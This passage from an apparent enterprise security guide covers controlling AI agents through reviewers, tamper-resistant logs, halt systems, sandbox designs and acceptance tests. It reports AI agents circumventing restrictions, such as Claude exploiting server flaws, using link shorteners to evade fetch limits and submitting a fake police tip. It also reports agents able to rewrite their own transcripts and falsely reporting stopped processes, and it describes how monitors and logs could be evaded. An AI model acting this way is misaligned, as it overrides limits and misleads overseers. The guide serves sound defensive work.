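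Model reviewers are only partly separate from the agent. They run outside it, so planted text can't simply switch them off, but they read text that the agent wrote. Li and colleagues tested the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI, using OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol as the reviewing model in both. They simulated five kinds of failure, including garbled replies, dropped connections and no reply at all. Both reviewers blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. Blocking is safer than letting an unreviewed action through, but an outage at the model's provider would leave the agent unable to take any action that needs review.

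The researchers also submitted harmless actions. Codex CLI's reviewer approved all 30, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. It blocked an action on a harmless test file as "irreversible local destruction", and the agent received a message that it could try another tool. That helps an agent recover from a mistaken block, but it is poor advice after a correct one. The sample is too small and the reviewing model too different to compare this result with Anthropic's 0.4%.

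Both reviewers receive the text of the action they judge. Codex CLI's reviewer also receives tool output and the agent's justification, and Codex CLI stores the reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent can write to. Li and colleagues deliberately did not look for text that would make a reviewer approve a harmful action, so their tests cover failures and ordinary work but not resistance to attack.

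## Record, detect and stop what agents do

No check on an agent's actions catches everything, so a company also needs ways to find the harmful actions that get through and to stop an agent that is still running.

### What a useful record holds

OpenAI recommends that companies record, at a minimum, who started the work, which agent acted and on what task, the relevant context and policy, the action and its destination, any approval or policy decision, and the result. Each record should also connect to the company's other security logs.

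Suppose the agent working on the parser bug follows the planted instruction, disables the security test and pushes the change to its own branch, as its token allows. The table compares two ways to log that push.

| Field | Log that names only the employee | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:42:17 | 10:42:17 |
| Who started the work | Developer | Developer |
| Task | – | Task 4471, "fix this parser bug" |
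| Agent and runtime | – | Coding agent, sandbox 12, developer's laptop |
| Action and destination | Push to the parser repository | Push to the branch "parser-fix" in the parser repository |
| Policy decision | – | Allowed by the rule for writing to this branch |
| Effect | Success | Changed the parser's source file and a security test |
| Recent inputs | – | Six source files, a contributor guide, two test reports |

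In the shorter log, the agent's actions look like the developer's normal work. An investigator with the fuller record can see that an agent assigned to fix a parser bug also changed a security test, and can check whether the contributor guide explains why.

Recording both the decision and the effect lets responders tell blocked attempts from completed ones. If the agent had tried to merge its change, the record would contain a refusal and no effect. OpenAI bases an incident's severity partly on what changed, so responders need to make this distinction quickly.

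Li and colleagues want records to link each action to the input that caused it. Nobody can yet do this exactly, because the model reads all its inputs as one sequence. A record can list what the model had read, but not which sentence caused the action.

An agent's name should come from its credential or the harness, not from text that an agent wrote. Li and colleagues had a helper agent put a forged sender label in its report to the main agent. Claude Code and Gemini CLI changed the text so that the label couldn't be mistaken for a real one. Codex CLI passed it on unchanged, and nothing distinguished it from a genuine label.

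### The agent's own transcript

The harness already saves a transcript of messages and tool calls. This transcript is often the best source for why an agent did something, but a company that uses it as an audit log has weak evidence of what happened, because the agent may be able to rewrite it. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex CLI could do so in bypass mode. An operating system avoids this problem by having its kernel write the audit trail where ordinary programs can't reach it.

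The tests showed that the files were writable, but did not show that agents tend to hide their mistakes. Still, an investigator who finds nothing suspicious in a writable transcript can't rule out that evidence was removed. The transcript may also contain messages that nobody sent, since all three products accepted forged records when they resumed a session.

Even an unaltered transcript can mislead. Li and colleagues point out that an agent may claim to have run a command without running it, so the harness's record of tool calls is better evidence than the model's description of them. The transcript's timestamps are likewise better evidence than the times an agent reports. The timestamps followed the computer's clock, but the agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs and could have repeated it in a report.

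### A log the agent can't alter

Li and colleagues call for an append-only log of every tool call, kept outside the agent. Append-only means that software can add entries but can't change or delete them.

CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes a chained log that agents can't modify. CrowdStrike sells endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches computers for signs of attack, and uses agents in its own security research. A supervisor process outside the sandbox starts each agent, restricts it with Landlock or Seatbelt, and passes its outgoing traffic through a proxy. The supervisor writes every enforcement decision and network event to the log.

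In a typical chained log, each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. The hash of entry n is hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ), where H is the hash function and eₙ is the entry's content. Editing an old entry changes its hash, so the later hashes no longer match.

The hash chain reveals an edit that leaves the later hashes unchanged, but someone with full control of the file could recalculate those hashes or delete the newest entries. The supervisor should therefore send each entry to another computer immediately after writing it. This also helps if an agent breaks out through a flaw in the kernel it shares with the supervisor. CrowdStrike acknowledges that its process sandbox can't prevent such an escape, and always combines it with containers and VMs.

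A company also has to decide how much to log. CrowdStrike logs the shell commands it blocks, those it sends to a person for approval (with the approver's name), and permitted commands it considers sensitive. This keeps the log short, but a harmful command that looks routine may leave no entry. Logging every tool call would record that command but produce more data to store and search. Neither approach records actions that bypass the checkpoint, such as when an agent uses files that a Strands Box user has given it direct access to.

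CrowdStrike reports that none of its attack-testing agents has escaped its sandbox. This is a vendor's account of its own system, so it supports the claim that companies can build such a log more strongly than the claim that nobody can defeat it.

### When isolation hides the agent

EDR software can usually observe an agent in a process sandbox, because the agent's commands run as ordinary processes on the computer. A VM hides those processes. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked Anthropic why their EDR couldn't see inside it. Cowork's VM appeared to the EDR as one opaque process, so if the agent ran a malicious program there, the EDR would have no separate process to examine.

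Anthropic lets administrators export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but concedes that this "is not the same as live monitoring". A security team could use the export to work out which files an attacker had taken, but it would come too late to stop the attacker from uploading them.

Installing monitoring software inside the VM would restore some visibility, though an agent that took control of the VM's kernel could switch it off. The harness could instead send events to the security team as they occur. A company can also monitor the VM's outside connections, such as its shared folders and network proxy. This still works if the agent controls the VM, and it probably covers what matters most for office work, because the agent can affect things outside the VM only through these connections.

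More visibility doesn't guarantee that anyone will recognise an attack. Anthropic warns that after planted text has caused an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request, with no later sign of trouble. That is true if the log lists only requests. If it also includes the task and the agent's inputs, an investigator could notice that the request had nothing to do with the task, but would first need a reason to look. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool output before the model reads it, which adds some delay and doesn't catch everything.

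### Endpoint, gateway and harness records

OpenAI recommends combining records from the endpoint, the access gateway and the harness, because each can be used to answer different questions. The three types of record also intrude on privacy in different ways.

| Source | What it can establish | What it misses | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Which programs ran and what state the computer was in | The agent's task, and activity inside a VM | It covers the employee's own activity too |
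| Gateway | Which action the agent attempted, where, and with what authority | Local actions, and traffic that takes another route | It may hold the full content of requests |
| Harness | What the user asked for, what the model read and why it acted | What a program does after the harness starts it | It may hold prompts, documents and customers' details |

For an agent that works mainly in business systems, the gateway is probably the best place to start, because most of the agent's important actions pass through it and the agent can't alter the gateway's log. A coding agent does much of its work on the laptop, so endpoint records matter more. Harness records are the most useful for explaining an action, but they are the easiest for the agent to alter and usually contain the most private material. In all 15 runs of the tests by Li and colleagues, text the agent had fetched was still in the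 session transcript after the task ended.

OpenAI advises against collecting content indiscriminately. A company can keep references and policy decisions, and remove or protect sensitive text. This works well for the parser bug, because the record can identify the exact version of each file and Git keeps the contents. A reference to a web page is less useful because the page may have changed by the time anyone investigates. A company could keep the full text of outside material for a few weeks, accessible only to a few investigators, and keep the rest of the record for longer.

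### What late detection costs

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken several kinds of unintended action on real websites. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that was supposed to require a token or fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

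One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. On 18 July, the model filled in the site's form as if it were someone who might have information about a murder.

*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police, who had not known about the tip until then, called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

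The tip did little damage because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Otherwise, investigators might have spent weeks on a false lead, with no way of knowing that a model had invented it. Anthropic shut down the automated test only after finding the tip, so the test could have submitted more forms before then.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. Even so, it turned off internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour.

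In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. It is therefore worth raising an alert when an agent is refused an action and then succeeds by another route. CrowdStrike similarly flags agents that keep reaching their usage limits. These alerts might have missed the police tip, because the test involved using real websites and submitting a form may not have triggered a refusal. A rule that flagged every form sent to an outside website could have caught it the same day. To detect the use of link shorteners, the record also needs to include the final address, because the first one identifies only the shortening service.

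Searching old records is slower and can miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which Anthropic disclosed in July. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January.

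Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found no further cases as serious as the first four.

In all four cases, the test's instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. A record of the intended settings would have been wrong too, so companies should log the connections agents actually make.

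*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic now uses to look for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Stopping work and revoking authority

OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. Ending a task may leave its token valid at another service, and revoking the token doesn't stop work already under way, so a response team may need to take several measures at once.

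| Measure | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the agent's requests to the model | New decisions by the agent | Commands already running; use of valid tokens |
| End the agent's processes | Work on that computer | Pipelines and other agents it started; use of stolen tokens |
| Revoke the agent's tokens | New requests to services that check for revocation | Local work; requests to services that accept a token until it expires |
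| Cut off the sandbox's network | Transfers to and from the sandbox | Local work; jobs on other computers |

If an agent is uploading customer records, cutting off its network access is probably the fastest way to limit the loss, but the team must still revoke its tokens in case someone has copied them. With Cowork, the team can revoke the session's token without affecting the user's own credentials.

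Ending the processes can also fail without any warning. Coding agents can start a background task, such as a test server, and carry on with other work while it runs. Li and colleagues tested whether Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI could stop such tasks. Claude Code reported success and deleted the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the task by sending the equivalent of Ctrl-C to its terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. Each product gave the same result in all five runs.

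Claude Code failed because the task's identifier referred to a wrapper, a small program that had started the real one. Ending the wrapper left the real program running. A response team should therefore check the operating system's list of processes instead of relying on the agent's report. Stopping the whole container or VM is more dependable because it ends every process inside. If the team can snapshot the VM first, it also keeps the evidence.

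### OpenAI's halt system

In November 2026, four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI described a central system for stopping models in its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks every research job that uses a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

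凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops jobs. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in each job, and can raise an alert or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because recent permissions are cached, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

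The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem. The Philadelphia tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and a faster halt would not have shortened that delay. Refusing model output also leaves commands running and tokens valid, so a job that had already started an upload might finish it unless another control stopped it.

Control Room also blocks output if it fails or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. An attacker therefore can't keep an agent running by disabling the system, but an outage stops every job that depends on it. OpenAI has applied this to all its frontier research jobs and is extending it to others. Its public products use separate controls.

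A company could build something similar by sending all its agents' model requests through one gateway that checks each task's identifier. It would have to choose carefully which alerts can trigger a halt automatically. Stopping a research job by mistake wastes some computing time, but stopping an invoice agent halfway through a batch of payments may leave staff to work out which suppliers it has paid. OpenAI advises companies to automate only narrow, pre-approved responses and to leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people.

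## Five ways to combine the controls

Companies rarely choose an agent's sandbox, identity and secret storage separately, because most of these come with the product they buy. The table compares four designs that companies can buy and one that researchers propose. The last column covers the case where an attacker controls the commands the agent runs.

| Design | Where the harness runs | Agent's identity | Where secrets are | Who sets policy | What stays protected |
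|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The laptop, in the user's account | The user's | The user's account | The user, unless an administrator locks the settings | Whatever the rules exclude, if the shared kernel holds |
| Separate session | The laptop, in the agent's account | Its own | The agent's secrets in its account, the user's in theirs | The developer and the IT department | The user's desktop and private files, if the shared kernel holds |
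| Local virtual machine (VM) | The VM, in Cowork's first version | A session token issued for the user | The host's credential store | The user and the administrator | Everything on the laptop outside the shared folders, if the VM holds |
| Remote machine | A server | A session token, or an account the company assigns | Outside the sandbox, apart from short-lived tokens | The administrator | The laptop, apart from folders and programs connected to the agent |
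| Rebuilt runtime | A trusted core, separate from the tools | Separate rights for each task or tool | The trusted core | The operator and the user | Other tasks' data and rights, if the core holds |

Two example agents show how the five combinations differ. A developer's coding agent fixes a parser bug and opens a draft pull request. An accounts clerk's invoice agent reads emails and invoices, matches the invoices with purchase orders and pays suppliers.

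### A process sandbox in the user's account

Claude Code's harness runs as an ordinary program in the developer's account and starts shell commands inside a sandbox. This suits the parser bug because the compiler, the tests and the private repository are already on the laptop, and the developer can judge most of Claude Code's commands.

The harness runs outside the sandbox, so a flaw in the harness bypasses the sandbox completely. Some flaws, for example, have let a project's settings take effect before the developer agreed.

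The same design would give little protection to the invoice agent, which mostly uses email and payment tools rather than shell commands. If those tools are MCP servers, the sandbox would not restrict payments.

### A Windows session of the agent's own

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is a software layer that converts a list of permitted files and network destinations into limits that the operating system enforces. Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent can change the site's repository and read the production server's configuration, but can't edit that configuration, even if that looks like the fastest way to finish. The policy is stored where the agent can't change it, because "an agent cannot be its own security authority".

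MXC offers two main kinds of isolation on Windows. Process isolation keeps the agent's code in the user's session, much like the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex. A session includes the desktop, clipboard, input devices and running programs that belong to one login. Session isolation separates the agent much further by giving it its own session and user account, according to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). The agent then can't type into the clerk's windows, read the clerk's clipboard or imitate a dialog box on the clerk's desktop. Windows also attributes the agent's activity to the agent's account, so investigators can distinguish it from the clerk's.

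Three other Microsoft products handle management. Entra issues identities to people and programs, Intune applies settings to company computers, and Agent 365 lets administrators find, monitor and restrict agents. Much of this was still planned when Microsoft introduced MXC in June 2026. The table compares the plans with what *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) and Microsoft's own announcement reported in October. The July date comes from Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check*.

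| Component | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MXC itself | Early preview | Generally available on Windows 11 |
| Agents that use it | GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenClaw | Also Codex and others, with Claude Code expected |
| Entra identities that separate an agent's activity from a user's | Part of the design for session isolation | Due "soon" |
| Intune policies for MXC | Planned | Due "soon", for process isolation |
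| Agent 365 controls for local agents in MXC | Preview planned for July | Due "soon" |
| MicroVMs | On the roadmap | VMs still a future option |

The July date was for a preview, so the October wording isn't proof of a delay. Microsoft announced further governance controls for agents at its November conference and presented MXC as the framework for them, according to *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (Noureen, 2026). A company planning to use the full combination should check which Entra and Intune functions work on its version of Windows, because MXC's general release covers only the containment layer.

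In June, MXC's roadmap also included Linux containers, which would use the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), a system for running Linux programs on Windows. *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that WSL's own containers became generally available in September, and that Intune can disable them or limit which sources they download from. A company can use those controls without waiting for MXC to support Linux containers.

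MXC uses one policy format on Windows, macOS and Linux and relies on each system's controls to enforce it. This saves developers from writing three sets of rules, but isolation on each system is only as strong as that system's controls.

Session isolation suits the invoice agent better than the coding agent. The invoice agent has a fairly stable job, so a company can give the agent's account access to one invoice folder and the accounting program without exposing the clerk's other files. But in June, Microsoft planned to start with non-interactive sessions, and an agent that has to operate the accounting program with a mouse and keyboard would need the fuller version planned for later.

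The coding agent needs the developer's tools and current files, which would be harder to share with a separate account. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a design that keeps a coding agent in the user's session, runs its tool calls in containers and labels its processes so that security staff can identify them. This design is close to Claude Code's, but it makes activity easier to attribute to the agent.

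### Cowork's local virtual machine

Anthropic first built Cowork as an agent that ran entirely in a VM on the user's computer. If the clerk shared a folder of invoices, the VM could access that folder and a folder of Claude's settings, but nothing else on the laptop. The clerk's credentials stayed in the laptop's credential store, and the VM received a more limited token for the session.

The harness ran inside the VM as an ordinary Linux user. No program outside the VM was authorised to exempt it from the VM's isolation, so neither planted text nor a tired user's approval could cause a command to run directly on the laptop, as either can in Claude Code. Two of the VM's six main isolation mechanisms also worked outside its kernel, so they would have kept working even if the agent had taken complete control of the VM.

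Anthropic later moved the harness's main loop onto the laptop so that a VM failure wouldn't disable Cowork. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, local sessions can still read files and fetch web pages during such a failure, but shell commands report that the workspace is unavailable. Claude can therefore help the user fix the problem.

This also means the VM no longer confines the file and web tools. In the first version, a faulty check on a file path could expose only files the VM could access. The same fault on the laptop might expose any file the clerk's account can open. Anthropic's view that the move weakens security only slightly holds for malicious code, which the VM still confines, but not for bugs in the company's own permission checks.

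Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of the VM for three other reasons:

- Companies found them harder to audit inside the VM.
- Updates to the VM could break software that the servers depended on.
- Some servers had to communicate with programs on the laptop, such as a database.

Cowork now treats a local MCP server like any other software the user installs. Administrators can disable local servers and desktop extensions on the computers they manage, but a server they allow runs outside the VM's limits. Remote MCP servers never ran on the user's computer, so the change didn't affect them.

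For the invoice agent, the VM protects the clerk's laptop better than the company's money, because payments go to an outside service through a permitted tool, whether that tool runs inside the VM or beside it. The coding agent benefits more, because building unfamiliar code may run a stranger's program. However, the developer has to get the project's tools working in the VM.

### A remote machine

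Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, with both the harness and the agent's commands on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic keeps local sessions for existing desktop deployments. On individual Pro and Max plans, local sessions cover only tasks that users started on their device before 6 October 2026. Organisations can turn off cloud sessions and keep local ones.

Suppose the clerk asks a cloud session to process the day's invoices. Anthropic creates a new sandbox for the session and destroys it at the end. Everything the sandbox sends passes through a proxy outside it, which allows only approved destinations. For large organisations on the Enterprise plan, the sandbox has no network access by default. The sandbox holds tokens that expire within hours, but not the tokens for connected services. When the agent uses a connector to the accounting system, Anthropic's servers make the call from outside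 the sandbox.

A malicious program in the sandbox therefore can't copy the accounting system's token, but if it gets the agent to request a payment, the connector may still carry it out.

Cloud sessions can also request files from the clerk's laptop or use its browser through Anthropic's desktop app, if the app is online. They can access files only in folders the clerk has connected, and the app checks permission for each local call. An attacker who controls the session could still damage a connected folder if the clerk has allowed the agent to edit it. Files opened this way also go to Anthropic's servers for processing. An administrator can require a recent login from a trusted device and fresh approval for every tool call that needs permission.

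Windows 365 for Agents gives each agent a Cloud PC, a Windows computer in Microsoft's cloud that the organisation manages through Intune. If an attacker takes over the agent, the organisation can discard that machine and start another. Microsoft had released the service by June 2026 and planned to add MXC later. Microsoft says it wants developers to be able to move between local and cloud execution without rewriting the agent's logic.

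The main difference between Cowork's sandbox and a Cloud PC is who administers the machine. The sandbox can't reach a company's private network, and the company's EDR software can't monitor it. A Cloud PC that the company manages could presumably run the EDR software and connect to the company's internal accounting server. Each connection makes the agent more useful but also lets an attacker who controls the agent reach another system.

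A remote machine suits the invoice agent when its email, purchase orders and payment service are already online. It also works well for a coding agent that runs unattended, because harmful code stays off the developer's laptop. But the private source code has to be on the remote machine, and the tests may fail if they depend on a database inside the company's network.

### A runtime with separate privileges

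These four designs put limits around the agent. Pirch and colleagues also propose limits inside it. They treat the model like an untrusted user of an operating system and the harness like the kernel, which must enforce the rules whatever that user does. Tools are like system calls, and third-party add-ons, called skills, are like programs.

Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a new context that contains only the data it needs, instead of using one shared context. Results would pass through defined channels. The harness would also keep the list of tools fixed, check their arguments and limit each skill to permissions the user has approved.

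The invoice agent could be split into two parts. The first would read emails but be unable to make payments. It would pass an invoice number and an amount to the second, which would have a capability to pay only that invoice. PORTICO, a research design, could supply such a capability. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that PORTICO issues a token for one subtask and revokes it when the subtask ends. The agent would therefore lose its right to pay before it opened the next email.

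Pirch and colleagues tested four OpenClaw-type agents against 16 attacks to see how far existing agents follow these principles. The attacks arrived through chat messages or malicious skills. Each agent ran in a VM that the researchers reset before every test, and a monitor in the VM's kernel recorded what the agent did. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table separates attacks on the host, such as stealing credentials or changing the agent's own code, from all other attacks. It leaves out attacks on features that an agent lacked.

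| Agent | Approach | Successful attacks on the host | Other successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, no sandbox by default | 5 of 5 | 11 of 11 |
| IronClaw | Security first, with many tools in WebAssembly | 1 of 5 | 6 of 7 |
| Nanobot | A small core, with its optional sandbox turned on | 0 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 1 of 5 | 10 of 11 |

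The sandboxes stopped nearly all the attacks on the host, and the two exceptions were due to small mistakes. They were much less effective against the other attacks. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a container and filters its network traffic, but skills and users inside the container still shared data, so a malicious skill could read what another skill had written.

Two attacks succeeded against all four agents. In one, a user obtained another user's private data from the agent they shared. In the other, the agent sent an unsolicited message to a third person. A coding agent with one user is less exposed to the first attack, but an invoice agent shared by an accounts department could reveal one clerk's work to another. Putting the shared agent in a VM or on a remote server would not prevent this, because both clerks' data would be inside the same boundary.

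Pirch and colleagues credit IronClaw's focus on security and smaller set of features for its result of seven successful attacks. Seven attacks also succeeded against Nanobot, even though more of the attacks applied to it. The comparison is therefore clearer evidence for turning on a sandbox than for any particular way of building the core.

The choice of model also mattered more than the researchers' conclusion suggests. Their main tests used the open-weight model Qwen3.5. When they repeated the attacks with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 worked against OpenClaw, while IronClaw's total only fell from seven to six. The researchers didn't fully adapt the attacks to each model, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than they did.

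None of the four agents separated the contexts of different tools, so the study shows what their designs lack but not how well a rebuilt runtime would work. Rashidi's survey of 39 papers includes more direct evidence. IsolateGPT, which separates an agent's third-party apps, adds less than 30% overhead on most of the queries its developers tested. The Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call before it runs, reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero under a strict policy. That result assumes that attackers can't compromise the checking software.

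Rashidi also found that researchers have almost never tested isolation designs and capability systems against each other on the same benchmark. We therefore can't say whether the invoice agent would be better protected in a rebuilt runtime or as an ordinary agent on a remote machine with good payment rules. All the enforcement designs in the survey depend on the policy writer being honest, and they don't address mistakes in the policy. More precise rights create more opportunities for such mistakes, since somebody has to specify each one.

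### Matching the design to the work

The best design depends mainly on where the agent can do serious harm.

| Design | Coding agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Best for supervised work on familiar code | Poor, because emails and payments go around it |
| Separate session | Awkward, because the agent needs the developer's tools and files | Good if the accounting software runs on the clerk's computer |
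| Local VM | Good for unfamiliar code | Protects the laptop but not the payments |
| Remote machine | Good for unattended work, if the code may leave the laptop | Best if the accounting systems are online |
| Rebuilt runtime | Limited benefit while the agent needs a general shell | Promising, but unproven |

The coding agent's most dangerous actions are the commands it runs on the developer's laptop, and a process sandbox restricts those without disrupting the work. A company should lock the sandbox's settings and give the agent a token that lets it propose changes but not merge them. Separate privileges for each tool would add less protection here, because a shell alone can do almost anything.

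The invoice agent's most dangerous actions take place in business systems. It needs its own identity so that a payment service can apply narrower limits to it than to the clerk. Running it on a remote machine keeps it away from everything else on the clerk's laptop. The company still needs rules on each payment's recipient and amount.

This agent is also the better candidate for a rebuilt runtime. Reading an invoice, matching it with an order and paying it are distinct steps that need different rights, and a company can list them in advance. A company could get some of the benefit without new research by running one agent that reads emails and another that makes payments, each on its own machine with its own account, and passing only a few checked fields between them.

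### Misuse of rights the task needs

None of the five designs prevents an agent from misusing a right that its task requires. Suppose a supplier bills the company for goods that never arrived. The purchase order is real, and the account and amount match. The agent concludes from a sentence in the supplier's email that somebody has confirmed the delivery. It then pays under its own identity, from a clean remote machine, using a capability that covers only that invoice. Similarly, the coding agent could add a subtle security flaw to the parser while staying on its permitted branch.

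In the Cowork file leak, the attacker also misused access that the product needed, but Anthropic could fix the problem because the attacker's key distinguished the bad upload from a normal one. A payment for missing goods, however, may match an honest payment in every field available to the payment service.

Narrower rights do help with a related problem, in which an agent does something harmless that nobody requested. Rashidi cites measured rates of up to 17.1% for such actions under realistic prompts, and notes that none of the survey's papers on access control or capabilities addresses them. The company can block an action by removing a right it needs if the task doesn't need that right too, but it can't remove the invoice agent's right to pay invoices.

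The company can instead make the harmful result depend on information or a decision that the agent doesn't control. In the missing goods example, the payment service could require a delivery record from the warehouse, entered by someone the agent can't impersonate. In the parser example, the colleague who reviews the change has to understand it well enough to notice the flaw.

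## Test whether the limits hold

A company that has chosen its controls still has to find out whether they work on its own computers. A setting may never reach a laptop, or may cover only some of the agent's tools once it gets there. An acceptance test, which an agent must pass before employees use it, can find both faults:

1. Confirm that the agent has loaded the intended policy.
2. On a test computer with the limits off, try each forbidden action, using a harmless marker in place of real data. This shows that the test itself works.
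3. Turn the limits on and try again. Every forbidden action should fail, and the agent's ordinary work should still succeed.
4. Change one component, such as the version of the harness, and repeat the test. Changing only one makes it easier to trace any difference in the results.

GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* recommends starting with a small group of devices. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* advises recording the client (the program the employee uses), the signed-in account, the harness and the machine that runs the commands. Without those details, a team may assume that a limit that held in one client holds in all of them.

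### Check that the policy has loaded

Administrators deploy managed settings to employees' computers, and users can't normally loosen them. In Claude Code, `/status` shows which source of managed settings is in force, and `claude doctor` lists any entries that Claude Code has dropped.

Anthropic explains that, by default, Claude Code takes most of its policy from a single source, even if a company has several. Suppose a file on each laptop blocks the agent from reading the developer's login key, and an administrator later sets a default model in Anthropic's web console. The console ranks higher, so Claude Code ignores most of the file, including the rule about the key. It shows no warning, although `/status` lists the file as skipped. Administrators can configure Claude Code to merge the sources instead.

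A policy can also arrive late. Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, normally picks up new managed settings within about an hour. In February 2026, two model launches triggered so many Copilot policy updates that they overwhelmed a queue and were delayed, according to GitHub's incident report (2026). No updates were lost, but a company running tests during the delay could have been testing its old policy.

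Some clients don't read every source of settings. A Claude Code session on Anthropic's servers doesn't read the settings file on the employee's laptop, and Claude Code doesn't fetch the console's settings in a Cowork session. GitHub (2026) warns that governance is "only as strong as its least-covered surface", so a company should repeat the test in every client its employees can use.

### Malformed policies

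A typing mistake can leave a policy unenforced even if it reaches the right computer. The table shows how recent versions of Claude Code handle several faults.

| Fault | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The settings file isn't valid JSON, the format it must use | Refuses to start |
| The operating system denies access to the only settings file | Starts without the file's rules |
| The setting that turns on the sandbox has an unreadable value | Treats the sandbox as required |
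| The list of blocked domains has an invalid entry | Withholds the company's list of approved domains too |
| The setting that makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start has an unreadable value | Ignores the setting |
| The minimum version has an unreadable value | Ignores the setting |

Before version 2.1.283, one invalid value outside the credential settings made Claude Code drop every sandbox setting except those for credentials. A mistake in the list of approved domains could therefore remove the requirement to use the sandbox, along with its file limits. A minimum-version setting would keep these releases from starting, but it also fails open.

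Anthropic chose to have Claude Code ignore an exit setting it can't read, so that one mistake couldn't stop sessions across a whole company. As a result, Claude Code may run commands unconfined on a laptop that lacks a component the sandbox needs. A tester can check for this by removing the component from a test computer.

According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, Copilot's command-line client disables bypass mode if the setting that controls it has an unrecognised value. The sandbox setting is less strict. If a computer can't run a sandbox and GitHub's server sends it a policy that requires one, the client may not apply the requirement. It blocks the model and tools only if the policy also sets `failIfUnavailable`. Before relying on either setting, an administrator should deploy a deliberately faulty policy to one test computer and see what still runs.

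### Try each forbidden action

The tests for the parser bug follow from the list of limits in the threat model. Each test uses a marker, such as a random string, that the tester can recognise wherever it appears.

| Forbidden action | Harmless marker | Evidence that the limit held |
|---|---|---|
| Read the login key | A dummy key at the real key's path | The key's text appears in no output or transcript |
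| Write outside the project folder | An empty file with a distinctive name | The file doesn't exist afterwards |
| Contact an unapproved address | A random string sent to a server the company runs | The server's log has no such request |
| Upload files with an outsider's credential | A second test account at an approved service | Nothing appears in that account |
| Merge the agent's own change | A disposable repository | The service records a refusal |
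| Read another program's token | A dummy token with no rights | The token appears in no output or transcript |

The dummy key has to replace the real one on the test computer. If it sat beside the real key under another name, a rule that named only the real file wouldn't cover it, and the test would fail even though the rule protected the real key. The tester should also check the result in the server's log or on the disk, because the agent's own report may be wrong.

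A tester needs to try each action separately through every tool that might perform it, and on every operating system the company uses. On macOS and Linux, Copilot's sandbox stops programs from bypassing its network proxy. On Windows, it relies on programs to follow the proxy settings. A test using a program that follows those settings would pass on all three systems, so the tester also needs to use a program that ignores them.

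A limit may also cover only some ways of adding a tool. In cloud sessions, Copilot's list of approved MCP servers doesn't apply to servers that a repository defines in a custom agent profile. GitHub suggests using its firewall to block the domains those servers need to start.

### Scripted runs and real-model runs

An agent may fail to read the dummy key because a control stopped it or because the model never tried. Testers need two kinds of run to distinguish these cases.

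In a scripted run, a script replaces the model. The tester can point the harness at a small local server that answers each request with a prewritten tool call, such as one to read the dummy key. The harness handles the call as if it came from the model, so the result depends on the harness and the controls around it. The same call should normally produce the same result, so a few runs of each action are enough.

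This set-up can interfere with the policy it is meant to test. If administrators change the address Claude Code uses to reach its model, Anthropic warns them to check whether Claude Code still fetches settings from the console. The tester should therefore check the loaded policy again with the script in place.

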